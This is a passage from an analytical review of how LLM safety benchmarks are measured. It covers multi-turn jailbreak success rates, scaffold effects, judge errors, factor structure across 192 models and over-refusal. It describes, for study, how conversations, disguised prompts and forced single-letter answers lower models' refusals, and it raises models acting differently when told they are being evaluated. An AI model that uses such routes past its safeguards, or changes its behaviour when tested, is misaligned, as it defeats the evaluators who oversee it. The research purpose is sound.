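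Repetition explains the changes in ranking much less well. Five independent tries would raise every model's ASR but leave the ranking unchanged. For GPT-5.4 the calculation predicts 13%, about half the actual rate, and for GPT-5.4 Mini it predicts 40%, more than three times the actual rate. Repetition can't explain the drop in the Nova models' ASRs at all, because extra tries can't lower an ASR.

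The software around a model might explain the Nova models' pattern. Cisco set out to test models without added safeguards, but Sambamoorthy and colleagues warn that some cloud providers apply content filters that customers can't switch off. A filter that reacts to suspicious conversations but misses encoded prompts would produce a similar pattern. Cisco doesn't say which models, if any, had such filters.

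Labelling errors are another possibility. The 2026 report takes its success labels from an existing dataset without rechecking them, and gives no figures for agreement between judges. In the 2025 study, Chang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and warned of false positives and negatives.

Cisco sells a product for protecting AI systems and says in its blog post that the results are meant to inform that product. The company gains if readers conclude that models need outside protection. It did publish the Nova results, which complicate that conclusion, but it overstates how far developers rely on single prompts. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, includes tests with simulated users in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

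For these reasons, Cisco's report compares two instruments but does not test measurement invariance, which would require using the same requests in both contexts. It does show that some of these models rank very differently on the two instruments.

### Keeping the request the same

Academic studies have come closer to holding the request constant. In *Dynamic Evaluation with Cognitive Reasoning for Multi-turn Safety of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) built CogSafe, in which a language model plays a user who pursues one harmful aim for up to five turns. They ran 1,790 test cases on eight models from 2024 and early 2025. Once a model gives an unsafe answer, CogSafe counts every later turn of that conversation as unsafe, so a model's safety score cannot rise from one turn to the next.

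Under this rule, a failure at turn 1 also counts at turn 5, which makes the two scores more alike. Dividing the turn 5 score by the turn 1 score removes that overlap. The last column below shows the result, which is the share of conversations safe at turn 1 that stayed safe through turn 5.

| Model | Safe at turn 1 | Safe through turn 5 | Share that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 92% | 93% |
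| Qwen2.5-plus | 85% | 35% | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 84% | 54% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 32% | 43% |
| Step-2 | 68% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 60% | 38% | 64% |
| Yi-Lightning | 42% | 6% | 15% |

The first two columns correlate at 0.65, and the first and last at 0.57. The best and worst models at turn 1 stayed best and worst, but several in the middle changed rank. Qwen2.5-plus began 25 points ahead of the Gemini model and finished 3 points behind it.

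When the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation), the models' order was much more stable. The two correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.90, even though every model was less safe with it at turn 1 and all but Qwen2.5-plus were less safe at turn 5. With only eight models, the difference between 0.57 and 0.90 could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that the first answer predicts later resistance to some extent, and better than Cisco's single-prompt results predict its conversation results.

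CogSafe's first message isn't a direct prompt either, since it usually presents the aim through a scenario and one or more persuasive strategies. The simulated user also writes each new message in response to the model, so the conversations differ between models.

*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with conversations built from the same harmful aims, and reports that ASR rose by up to 44.8% in six-turn conversations. That figure comes from the five categories with the lowest ASR on single prompts. Some of those categories will have scored low partly by luck and would be expected to rise on any second test, so 44.8% probably overstates the effect. The single prompts also came from an attack generator, so the comparison again included no plain requests.

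ASR doesn't always rise with more turns. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compared single prompts with conversations on a global and a local set of questions. On the global set, the average ASR of the 4-billion-parameter Phi model rose from 9.34% to 35.38% in conversation. On the local set, most models failed less often in conversation, and Qwen-2 7B's ASR fell from 79.29% to 8.59%. Cisco's Nova models are therefore not the only ones whose ASR fell in conversation, and whether it rises or falls may depend on the requests as much as on the model.

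Results have been more uniform in longer conversations with a persistent attacker. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations to turn 11, and a sample of them to turn 101. Safe answers became less common in every model tested, and the decline continued beyond turn 11.

The gap between single prompts and conversations doesn't seem to be consistent within a model family. Of the eight models Chang and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 1B had the smallest gap, and they suggested that Google's emphasis on safety might explain it. But *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models on harmful questions accompanied by images, found that Gemma 3 models of every size it tested had the largest rise in ASR from single prompts to two-turn conversations. In Cisco's 2026 report, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest rise.

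### What a matched design would need

An adaptive conversation differs from a single prompt in several ways at once. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that an attack's higher success rate may come from better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or more attempts. A matched design would use the same set of harmful requests throughout and add each of these elements separately.

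| Version of the same request | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt, sent once | Nothing (the baseline) |
| Direct prompt, sent several times in fresh chats | More tries |
| Fixed conversation, identical for every model | Earlier messages as context |
| Adaptive messages to a model with no memory of earlier ones | More tries and adaptation by the attacker |
| Adaptive conversation | All of these together |

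In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built the fourth version for 21 scenarios involving AI agents. When they counted only the attacker's first message, the ASR was between 0% and 1%. Their attacker sees every earlier reply, but the model under attack treats each message as a new interaction, so any additional success in later rounds must come from repetition or from what the attacker has learned.

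The fixed conversation is the best version for an invariance test because every model answers the same items. But a script can't respond to a refusal, so it may stop making sense after one. Researchers would also need to give the judge the same information in every version, run each request several times, and include harmless conversations of the same length.

Such a study would also need many models. Cisco's leaderboard already lists more than 100 model configurations under both single-prompt and conversational testing, so Cisco could provide much of what the study needs by using the same requests in both tests and publishing the result for each request.

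## Agent pipelines, answer formats and scoring rules

A fair comparison needs more than identical requests, because a score also depends on how researchers collect and mark the answers. If that procedure changes along with the context, a gap between two scores may have little to do with the model. Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* measures how large such effects can be by comparing models that answer directly with the same models inside *scaffolds*, software that splits up, passes on or checks a model's work.

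It tested six models as they stood in February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Each received up to 2,617 items four times, once directly and once through each of three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gringras preregistered the main hypotheses and analysis, recording them publicly before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick the analysis that gives the most striking result.

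The four benchmarks measure milder failures than helping with serious harm. BBQ tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when they answer questions about a short passage, and TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. The third tests *sycophancy*, here the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The fourth combines 375 harmless requests that look harmful with 125 unsafe ones, and only the unsafe ones resemble the direct prompts in a refusal benchmark. The study can therefore show that the test procedure affects safety scores in general, but not how much it would change a refusal rate for serious harm.

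### Three scaffolds

The first scaffold, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers. In the second, another copy of the model criticises the draft answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate model calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

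| Setting | Answers scored as safe | Change from direct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | -0.8 pp |
| Critic | 75.0% | -0.8 pp |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | -7.3 pp |

Gringras had decided in advance to treat an average change within 2 percentage points as negligible. The changes from ReAct and the critic were within that limit, but the change from map-reduce clearly wasn't. He built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowers the average by 5.6 points without Opus.

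The critic's average effect is small because larger changes cancel out. It raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points, but on BBQ questions where the passage gave the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Over-caution may explain the drop. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the instructions for reviewing the answer. Minimal instructions changed each model's BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, while instructions to check aggressively for bias lowered it by 2 to 22 points. With the aggressive instructions, models also answered "unknown" far more often when the passage contained the answer. BBQ marks those answers as failures, although they are overcautious rather than biased.

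Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by 19.3 points but raised scores on the refusal benchmark by 8.4. Part of that rise came from models refusing fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37% of them, down from 57%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe requests, 83% instead of 94%. Because the benchmark has three harmless requests for every unsafe one, a model can raise its total score while getting worse at refusing unsafe requests.

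### The missing answer options

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are all multiple choice, and map-reduce usually failed to pass the answer options on to the workers. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the inputs to the splitting step contained options, but at most five of the inputs at any worker position did. The workers therefore answered an open question. The final call still had the options and had to match the workers' answers to an option.

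Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items on five models with the answer options added to every worker's prompt, to see how much of the drop came from leaving them out.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
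| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options seem to explain most of the loss for three of the models, less than half for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may account for some of the recovery. Anyone who runs these tests through this scaffold will still get the lower scores. But for Opus, the drop is mostly due to a fault in how the software passes on the question, which a developer could fix without retraining the model.

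### Multiple choice and open answers

Gringras also gave five models the same 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, served as a comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 pp |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 pp |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 pp |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | -9.2 pp |

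A simple program read the multiple-choice letters, while a language model judged the open-ended answers, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring. Because open-ended scores were higher in some cases and lower in others, adding a fixed amount to a multiple-choice score can't convert it into an open-ended one.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* also reports that format can change how models rank, but its evidence for this is weak. On the 70 sycophancy questions in this experiment, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57% to 42% in multiple-choice form, and Opus beat GPT-5.2 by 75% to 60% in open-ended form. However, Opus led by 49% to 42.5% on the 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions in the main study, so the change in ranking may come from which 70 questions were in the smaller set.

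### Opposite changes behind a flat average

The evidence that scaffolds can change how models rank is stronger. On the sycophancy test, the average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion changed by only 0.4 points under map-reduce, but the shares for individual models changed a lot.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | -16.8 pp |
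| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | -4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |

The effect of the context depends on the model (a *model-by-context interaction*). A uniform change in difficulty couldn't have lowered one model's score by 17 points and raised another's by 19. Someone who chose Opus over GPT-5.2 because of its direct score would have ended up with the more sycophantic system.

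Four of the five models started as much as 38 points apart and finished within 4 points of each other. Map-reduce seems to have removed most of the differences between them. This would happen if the answers now depended more on the scaffold than on the model's own tendency to agree, which corresponds to a lower loading in the earlier equation.

How models split the question may also matter. Each sycophancy question comes with a description of the user, and some models copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus did this for half of the questions. It resisted the user's opinion in 19% of those cases and 46% of the others. Gringras did not plan this comparison in advance, and the user's opinion may simply have been harder to resist in the questions where Opus copied the details.

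### How well an overall score generalises

If models change places between benchmarks and scaffolds, an average over all of them may be a poor guide to how they would rank on a different set. *Generalizability theory*, a branch of psychometrics, estimates how poor. For a design like this one, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{msb}}{n_s n_b}}$$

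Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models that holds across all scaffolds and benchmarks. The terms $\sigma^2_{ms}$ and $\sigma^2_{mb}$ measure how much the models' relative positions change from scaffold to scaffold and from benchmark to benchmark, and $\sigma^2_{msb}$ is the remaining variance, including noise. The study has four settings (counting direct calls as one) and four benchmarks, so $n_s$ and $n_b$ are both 4. $G$ would be 1 if the gaps between models were the same in every setting and benchmark, and 0 if the models had no consistent differences.

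The estimate of $G$ is 0.251. Gringras puts $\sigma^2_m$ at about 0.00069, so a model's lasting difference from the average is typically 2.6 points. Given that $G$, the other terms must add up to about 0.0021, or a typical error of 4.5 points. If both estimates are right, the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds affects a model's overall score more than the lasting differences between models do. Most of the error comes from the benchmarks, so adding more would raise $G$, to a predicted 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight settings.

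With only five models, the estimate of $G$ is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). The estimate also depends on the analysis, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and falling to 0 on the data before exclusions.

The study therefore gives no good reason to trust a single overall score, but it doesn't show that such a score is worthless. A low $G$ also doesn't mean that the individual benchmarks are unreliable. Bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal are different properties, and a model can be good at one and bad at another, so the average of even four perfect tests could generalise badly.

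### Forcing a letter

An answer format can also nearly eliminate refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the original questions and on open-ended versions with the answer options removed. Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice version of a question, even if it refused the open-ended version in more than half of its runs. It also answered these often-refused questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused.

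The instruction to reply with a single letter made Llama less likely to refuse. When Llama saw the question and options without that instruction, the probability that it would begin with "I", its usual first word in a refusal, was about 50% on the questions it tended to refuse. Adding the instruction to either the user message or the system prompt cut this to about 5%.

Epifantsev and colleagues then used a tool that estimates which word a model is likely to produce at each of the layers through which it processes text. In the open-ended form, signs of a refusal built up gradually from about layer 11 of Llama. In the multiple-choice form, the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18, and no refusal built up.

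A second measurement used the *refusal direction*, a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes prompts a model refuses from those it accepts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with this pattern, the questions Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and under 0.04 in multiple-choice form. The multiple-choice scores were close to those of harmless prompts, which scored about 0.03.

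Both results are correlations. To test for a cause, the researchers disabled the ten components of Llama that contributed most to choosing a letter. The probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random components had little effect. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But 5% is far below the 50% without the letter instruction, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Refusals didn't return in Qwen. Nobody has repeated the experiment on larger models.

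A model that answers with a letter isn't necessarily behaving badly, because one letter tells the user much less than a written explanation would. WMDP works as a test of what a model knows, but its results aren't evidence about refusal. The same problem could arise in pipelines that ask a model for a category label or a yes or no, although Epifantsev and colleagues didn't test any.

### Scoring rules and judges

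The scoring rule alone can create an apparent effect. An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* counted refusals with a keyword rule that searched for stock phrases. Gringras later had a language model judge the same answers, and found that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, a 14-point drop for DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 4-point rise under the model judge, and the share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak information fell from 39% to 4%. The keyword rule worked badly on the long reasoning that scaffolds produce, so its errors depended on the context.

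A programming error had a similar effect. Gringras compared three commercial scaffolds on factual questions and found a 48-point gap between two of them. One tended to produce single letters and the other long sentences, and the scoring program had counted the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error only by reading the raw answers, after statistical checks had missed it.

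Language models are better judges than keyword rules, but they agree with each other much more about refusals than about harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks and had two judges, a Llama model and a Qwen model, label every answer. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each model complied harmfully had a correlation of only 0.356. On one benchmark, the Llama judge labeled 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to toxic prompts as harmful, while the Qwen judge labeled 1.12% as harmful. Most of the disagreements were about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help.

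One of the researchers checked 50 cases in which the judges were said to disagree, and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those counts can't both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50 cases, because at most one of two disagreeing judges can match the human label. The judges must have agreed in some of the cases, so the check doesn't show which judge is better on disputed answers.

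Unreliable labels also weaken the audit's main finding. Al Hasan and Biswas report almost no correlation (-0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, and conclude that the first is essentially useless for predicting the second. If we treat the agreement between the judges as the reliability of the scores, the attenuation formula caps the expected correlation at about 0.6, even if the true relationship is perfect. With only 21 models, the audit could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

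### How accurate are judges on disguised prompts?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how well automated judges match human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 replies to disguised or otherwise manipulated prompts. The best, JADES, matched the human label 92% of the time, and HarmBench's judge did so 88% of the time. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, found that four judges, including HarmBench's, did little better than chance on average.

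Most of the disagreement probably comes from which replies each study used. Mu's set included plain refusals, which are easy to label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* included only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, so it left out the easy refusals. According to its counts, people considered 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages. The "coin flip" result therefore applies only to judges' performance on difficult cases.

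Difficult cases matter here because disguised prompts tend to produce more of them, including answers that appear to comply but contain nothing useful. Judge accuracy also depended on the combination of model and method. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct prompts and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

A judge's errors on single replies don't always distort the total much, because they can partly cancel out. Mu also tested the judges on 330 replies, none of which were refusals. People had labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge had a precision of only 65%, so about a third of the replies it flagged were failed attacks, but it also missed some real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 replies, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels.

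A judge's errors accumulate when an attack gets many tries and needs only one success. If a model always answers safely and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false success in 50 tries is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50).

One method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* made as many as 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison of methods, it had the highest attack success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

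### False context effects and how to find them

Suppose a judge catches a share $t$ of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. If the true ASR is $p$, the reported one is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}} = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

In the imaginary example below, the judge always catches 90% of unsafe answers, and neither model behaves differently when the requests are disguised. But model A's stories are hard for the judge to read, so it wrongly flags more of them.

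| Model and context | True ASR | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | 5% | 1% | 5.5% |
| A, disguised | 5% | 15% | 18.8% |
| B, direct | 10% | 1% | 9.9% |
| B, disguised | 10% | 3% | 11.7% |

The judge's errors alone make disguise appear to have more than tripled A's failure rate and made A less safe than B. A judge can also miss harmful answers, which would make a disguise look less effective than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points.

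The best check is to have people label a random sample of replies from every context and every model, without telling them what the judge decided. The sample has to include replies the judge marked as safe, or it can't show how many unsafe ones the judge missed. A researcher can then estimate $t$ and $f$ separately for each context and solve for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}} - f}{t - f}$$

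For A's disguised prompts, this gives (18.75 - 15) / (90 - 15), or 5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the unsafe answers the judge missed. Both corrections need many labels. With 200 safe answers per context, an error rate of 15% has a margin of about 5 points either way, which is too wide to separate models with similar scores.

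Researchers can also test the judge directly by rewriting answers that people have already labelled as stories or verse, without changing what the answers reveal, and checking whether the judge's labels change. Adding more judges is less useful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several kinds of request and were still often wrong.

Without human labels, a researcher can at least calculate how large the judging error would have to be to explain a rise in ASR. In the verse study by Bisconti and colleagues, the ASR rose from 8% in prose to 43% in verse. If the true rate had stayed at 8%, the judges would have had to wrongly flag about 38% of the safe answers to poems. In Mu's set of difficult replies, the JailbreakBench judge wrongly flagged about 12%. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but a 12% error that affected only some models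 could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

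## Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models: one property or several

The comparisons of verse, tales and conversations cover about 30 models at most, too few to show how many traits underlie the scores. In August 2026, Rivera and colleagues published item response theory (IRT) models fitted to the results of 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. The chat models range from small open-weight models to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The benchmarks include AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which mostly state their requests openly, and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which disguises them.

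### From answers to factors

The benchmarks contain 5,255 items. Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero, and Rivera and colleagues scored the answers with each benchmark's prescribed method. They dropped items that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How it scores answers | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
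| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| Humanities benchmark | Refusing disguised harmful requests | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language-model judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
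| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Small trained classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for stock phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling sensitive health requests | Search for stock phrases | Contextual harm |

The last column comes from a three-step calculation. First, the researchers fitted the two-parameter curve described earlier to each benchmark separately, which gave every model one trait estimate per benchmark. Then they correlated the estimates for each pair of benchmarks across the 134 models with a valid score on every item, which gave 28 correlations. Finally, they used *factor analysis* to look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce those correlations.

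If a single trait lay behind all eight benchmarks, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings on it:

$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

The published figures are far from fitting this rule. If the two benchmarks in each pair have equal loadings, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate at 0.89, would each need a loading of about 0.94. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52, would each need about 0.72. HarmBench and TruthfulQA would then have to correlate at about 0.68, positively or negatively. But in the three-factor solution, the factors behind these two pairs correlate at only 0.01.

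A single factor explains 47% of the variance in the trait estimates and fits poorly, with an error index of 0.32 when the convention is less than 0.06. Two factors explain 69% of the variance. Three explain 77% and reach 0.97 on a fit index that should exceed 0.95. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one general factor explained 65.6% of the variance in ability benchmarks. The models and methods differ, but a single general factor seems to describe safety less well than ability.

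The evidence for more than one factor is much stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Rivera and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the items at once and checked how well it predicted the answers of language models they had left out. Adding a second factor improved the predictions most, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth helped little. Two factors scored best on another criterion, which penalises complexity more heavily. The researchers say they can't decide between two and three.

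### Where the plain and disguised requests fall

The humanities benchmark shares a factor with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Across 134 models, those that refuse more of the openly stated requests also tend to refuse more of the disguised ones. This supports the claim that models keep roughly the same order when requests are disguised. It doesn't show that score levels carry over, and disguising the requests changed those greatly.

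AdvBench has the plainest requests of all, but it falls on a different factor from HarmBench, along with a set of health questions. The two factors are related (0.65), but they don't separate plain requests from disguised ones. The five benchmarks that count refusals of harmful requests are spread over all three factors.

The factor names don't help explain this. AdvBench is an odd fit for the "contextual harm" factor, since its requests come with no context, and Do-Not-Answer is an odd fit for "truthfulness". Rivera and colleagues warn that the names describe which benchmarks group together and don't necessarily refer to validated constructs.

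The scoring methods fit the factors better than the names do. All four benchmarks on the first factor use language-model judges, the two on the second use small trained models, and the two on the third search for stock phrases. If the benchmarks were split at random into groups of four, two and two, the chance of matching the scoring methods this closely would be 1 in 210. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because it counts the second factor's classifier and similarity measure as one method, a choice that is easier to make after seeing the result.

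Searching for stock phrases can easily produce a separate factor, because the score depends on both whether a model refuses and whether it uses the expected words. For example, a model that politely changes the subject would look unsafe on AdvBench and safe on HarmBench. Xie and colleagues found that such searches agreed poorly with human labels. Rivera and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they release their data, so someone could rescore the AdvBench answers with a language-model judge and see whether AdvBench moves to the first factor. Until then, AdvBench's separate factor is weak evidence that the plainest requests measure a different property.

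The shared factor is also limited evidence for transfer, because the factor analysis compares whole benchmarks with different requests, topics and judges. It can't show what happens when the same request changes form. It also gives the humanities benchmark a single trait estimate, which hides any differences in results across its five disguises. The researchers didn't test measurement invariance, which would have required matched requests.

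### Refusing harm or refusing anything

OR-Bench-Hard, the fourth benchmark on the refusal factor, consists of harmless requests, and a model scores well by answering them. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are between -0.67 and -0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, a failing known as *over-refusal*. Scores may carry over from HarmBench to the humanities benchmark because of a general readiness to refuse that involves little recognition of harm.

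The published correlations allow a rough check on how far this goes. A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly two scores would agree among models with the same score on a third. For HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, holding OR-Bench-Hard constant, it is

$$\frac{0.89 - (-0.77)(-0.67)}{\sqrt{(1-0.77^2)(1-0.67^2)}} \approx 0.79$$

The two benchmarks still agree well among models that refuse harmless requests equally often, so over-refusal doesn't explain all of their agreement. The rest could come from similar wording and similar judges as well as from recognition of harm. Because both benchmarks state most of their requests openly, repeating the calculation with the humanities benchmark in place of SORRY-Bench would be a better test of transfer.

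The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no sign of this trade-off, with a correlation of -0.03 across 21 models. Its unreliable labels don't fully explain why. They would shrink a true correlation of -0.7 to about -0.4, and a sample of 21 models would then give a result as weak as -0.03 only about once in 25 times. The choice of models and requests probably matters too. The larger sample and the more reliable scores support the trade-off, and OR-Bench had already reported one across 32 models.

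Averaging safety benchmarks works badly here because refusing raises a model's score on HarmBench and lowers it on OR-Bench-Hard, so the two scores partly cancel out. Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, then tried to recover the models' order on that average from 25 well-chosen items. The recovered order correlated with the full one at 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three scores rose with strictness, the correlation was 0.96. This second average is easier to measure, but it measures strictness.

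### Why refusal rate can misrank models

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used matched prompts to separate strictness from recognition of risk. They wrote 47 sets of three computational biology tasks. Each task in a set involves the same kind of work, such as designing a molecule that binds to a protein, but on a different protein. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the "dual-use" version uses one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. In May 2026 the researchers ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models.

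Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well a model told the versions apart, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{risky}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{benign})$$

J is 1 for a model that refuses every risky prompt and no benign one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often, whatever its refusal rate. The researchers calculated J twice, once with the dual-use prompts as the risky ones and once with 15 separate, explicitly harmful prompts.

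| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J, dual-use | J, explicitly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
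| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but barely distinguished between the prompt versions. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first on both versions of J. Claude Opus 4.5 and the newer Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts. Its overall refusal rate was 16 percentage points (pp) higher, which a reader could mistake for progress on safety.

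The paper's claim that refusal rate "misranks" models applies mainly to the strict ones. Among the seven models that refused more than 40% of prompts, refusal rate and the first version of J have a rank correlation of -0.77, so refusal rate is a poor way to choose among them. Over all 19 models the correlation is 0.78, mainly because a model that refuses almost nothing also fails to distinguish between versions of a prompt. Refusal rate is therefore still a fair way to spot models with hardly any safeguards on this subject.

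With the explicitly harmful prompts as the risky set, the correlation over all 19 models drops to 0.35. The two versions of J differ because it isn't obvious that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which have a legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped with most of the dual-use prompts and refused nearly all of the explicitly harmful ones, which some biologists would call good judgment. GPT-5.4 Mini showed the reverse pattern. The scoring may partly explain this, because the 15 harmful prompts were scored by a phrase search and this model often deflected requests without openly declining them.

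Some of these refusals may come from a filter in front of the model rather than the model itself. Weidener and colleagues suspect this of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% of which cited safety policy. A company that accesses the same model another way might see different results.

The biology results poorly predict how models respond to disguised requests. Grok 4.20, which was best at telling risky from benign biology prompts, did worse than average in the humanities benchmark, as did the model from Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K2.6. The subjects differ, and developers may guard biology more closely than other topics. But if strict models readily refused anything, Moonshot AI's should have refused more of the scholarly disguises too.

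### Telling a model to be careful

An experiment by Rivera and colleagues shows how easily a model's tendency to refuse can change, although a trait is supposed to belong to the test-taker. They gave models 196 of HarmBench's plain requests, with standing instructions saying that the model was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. They wanted to know whether an auditor could detect a model that behaves differently when tested.

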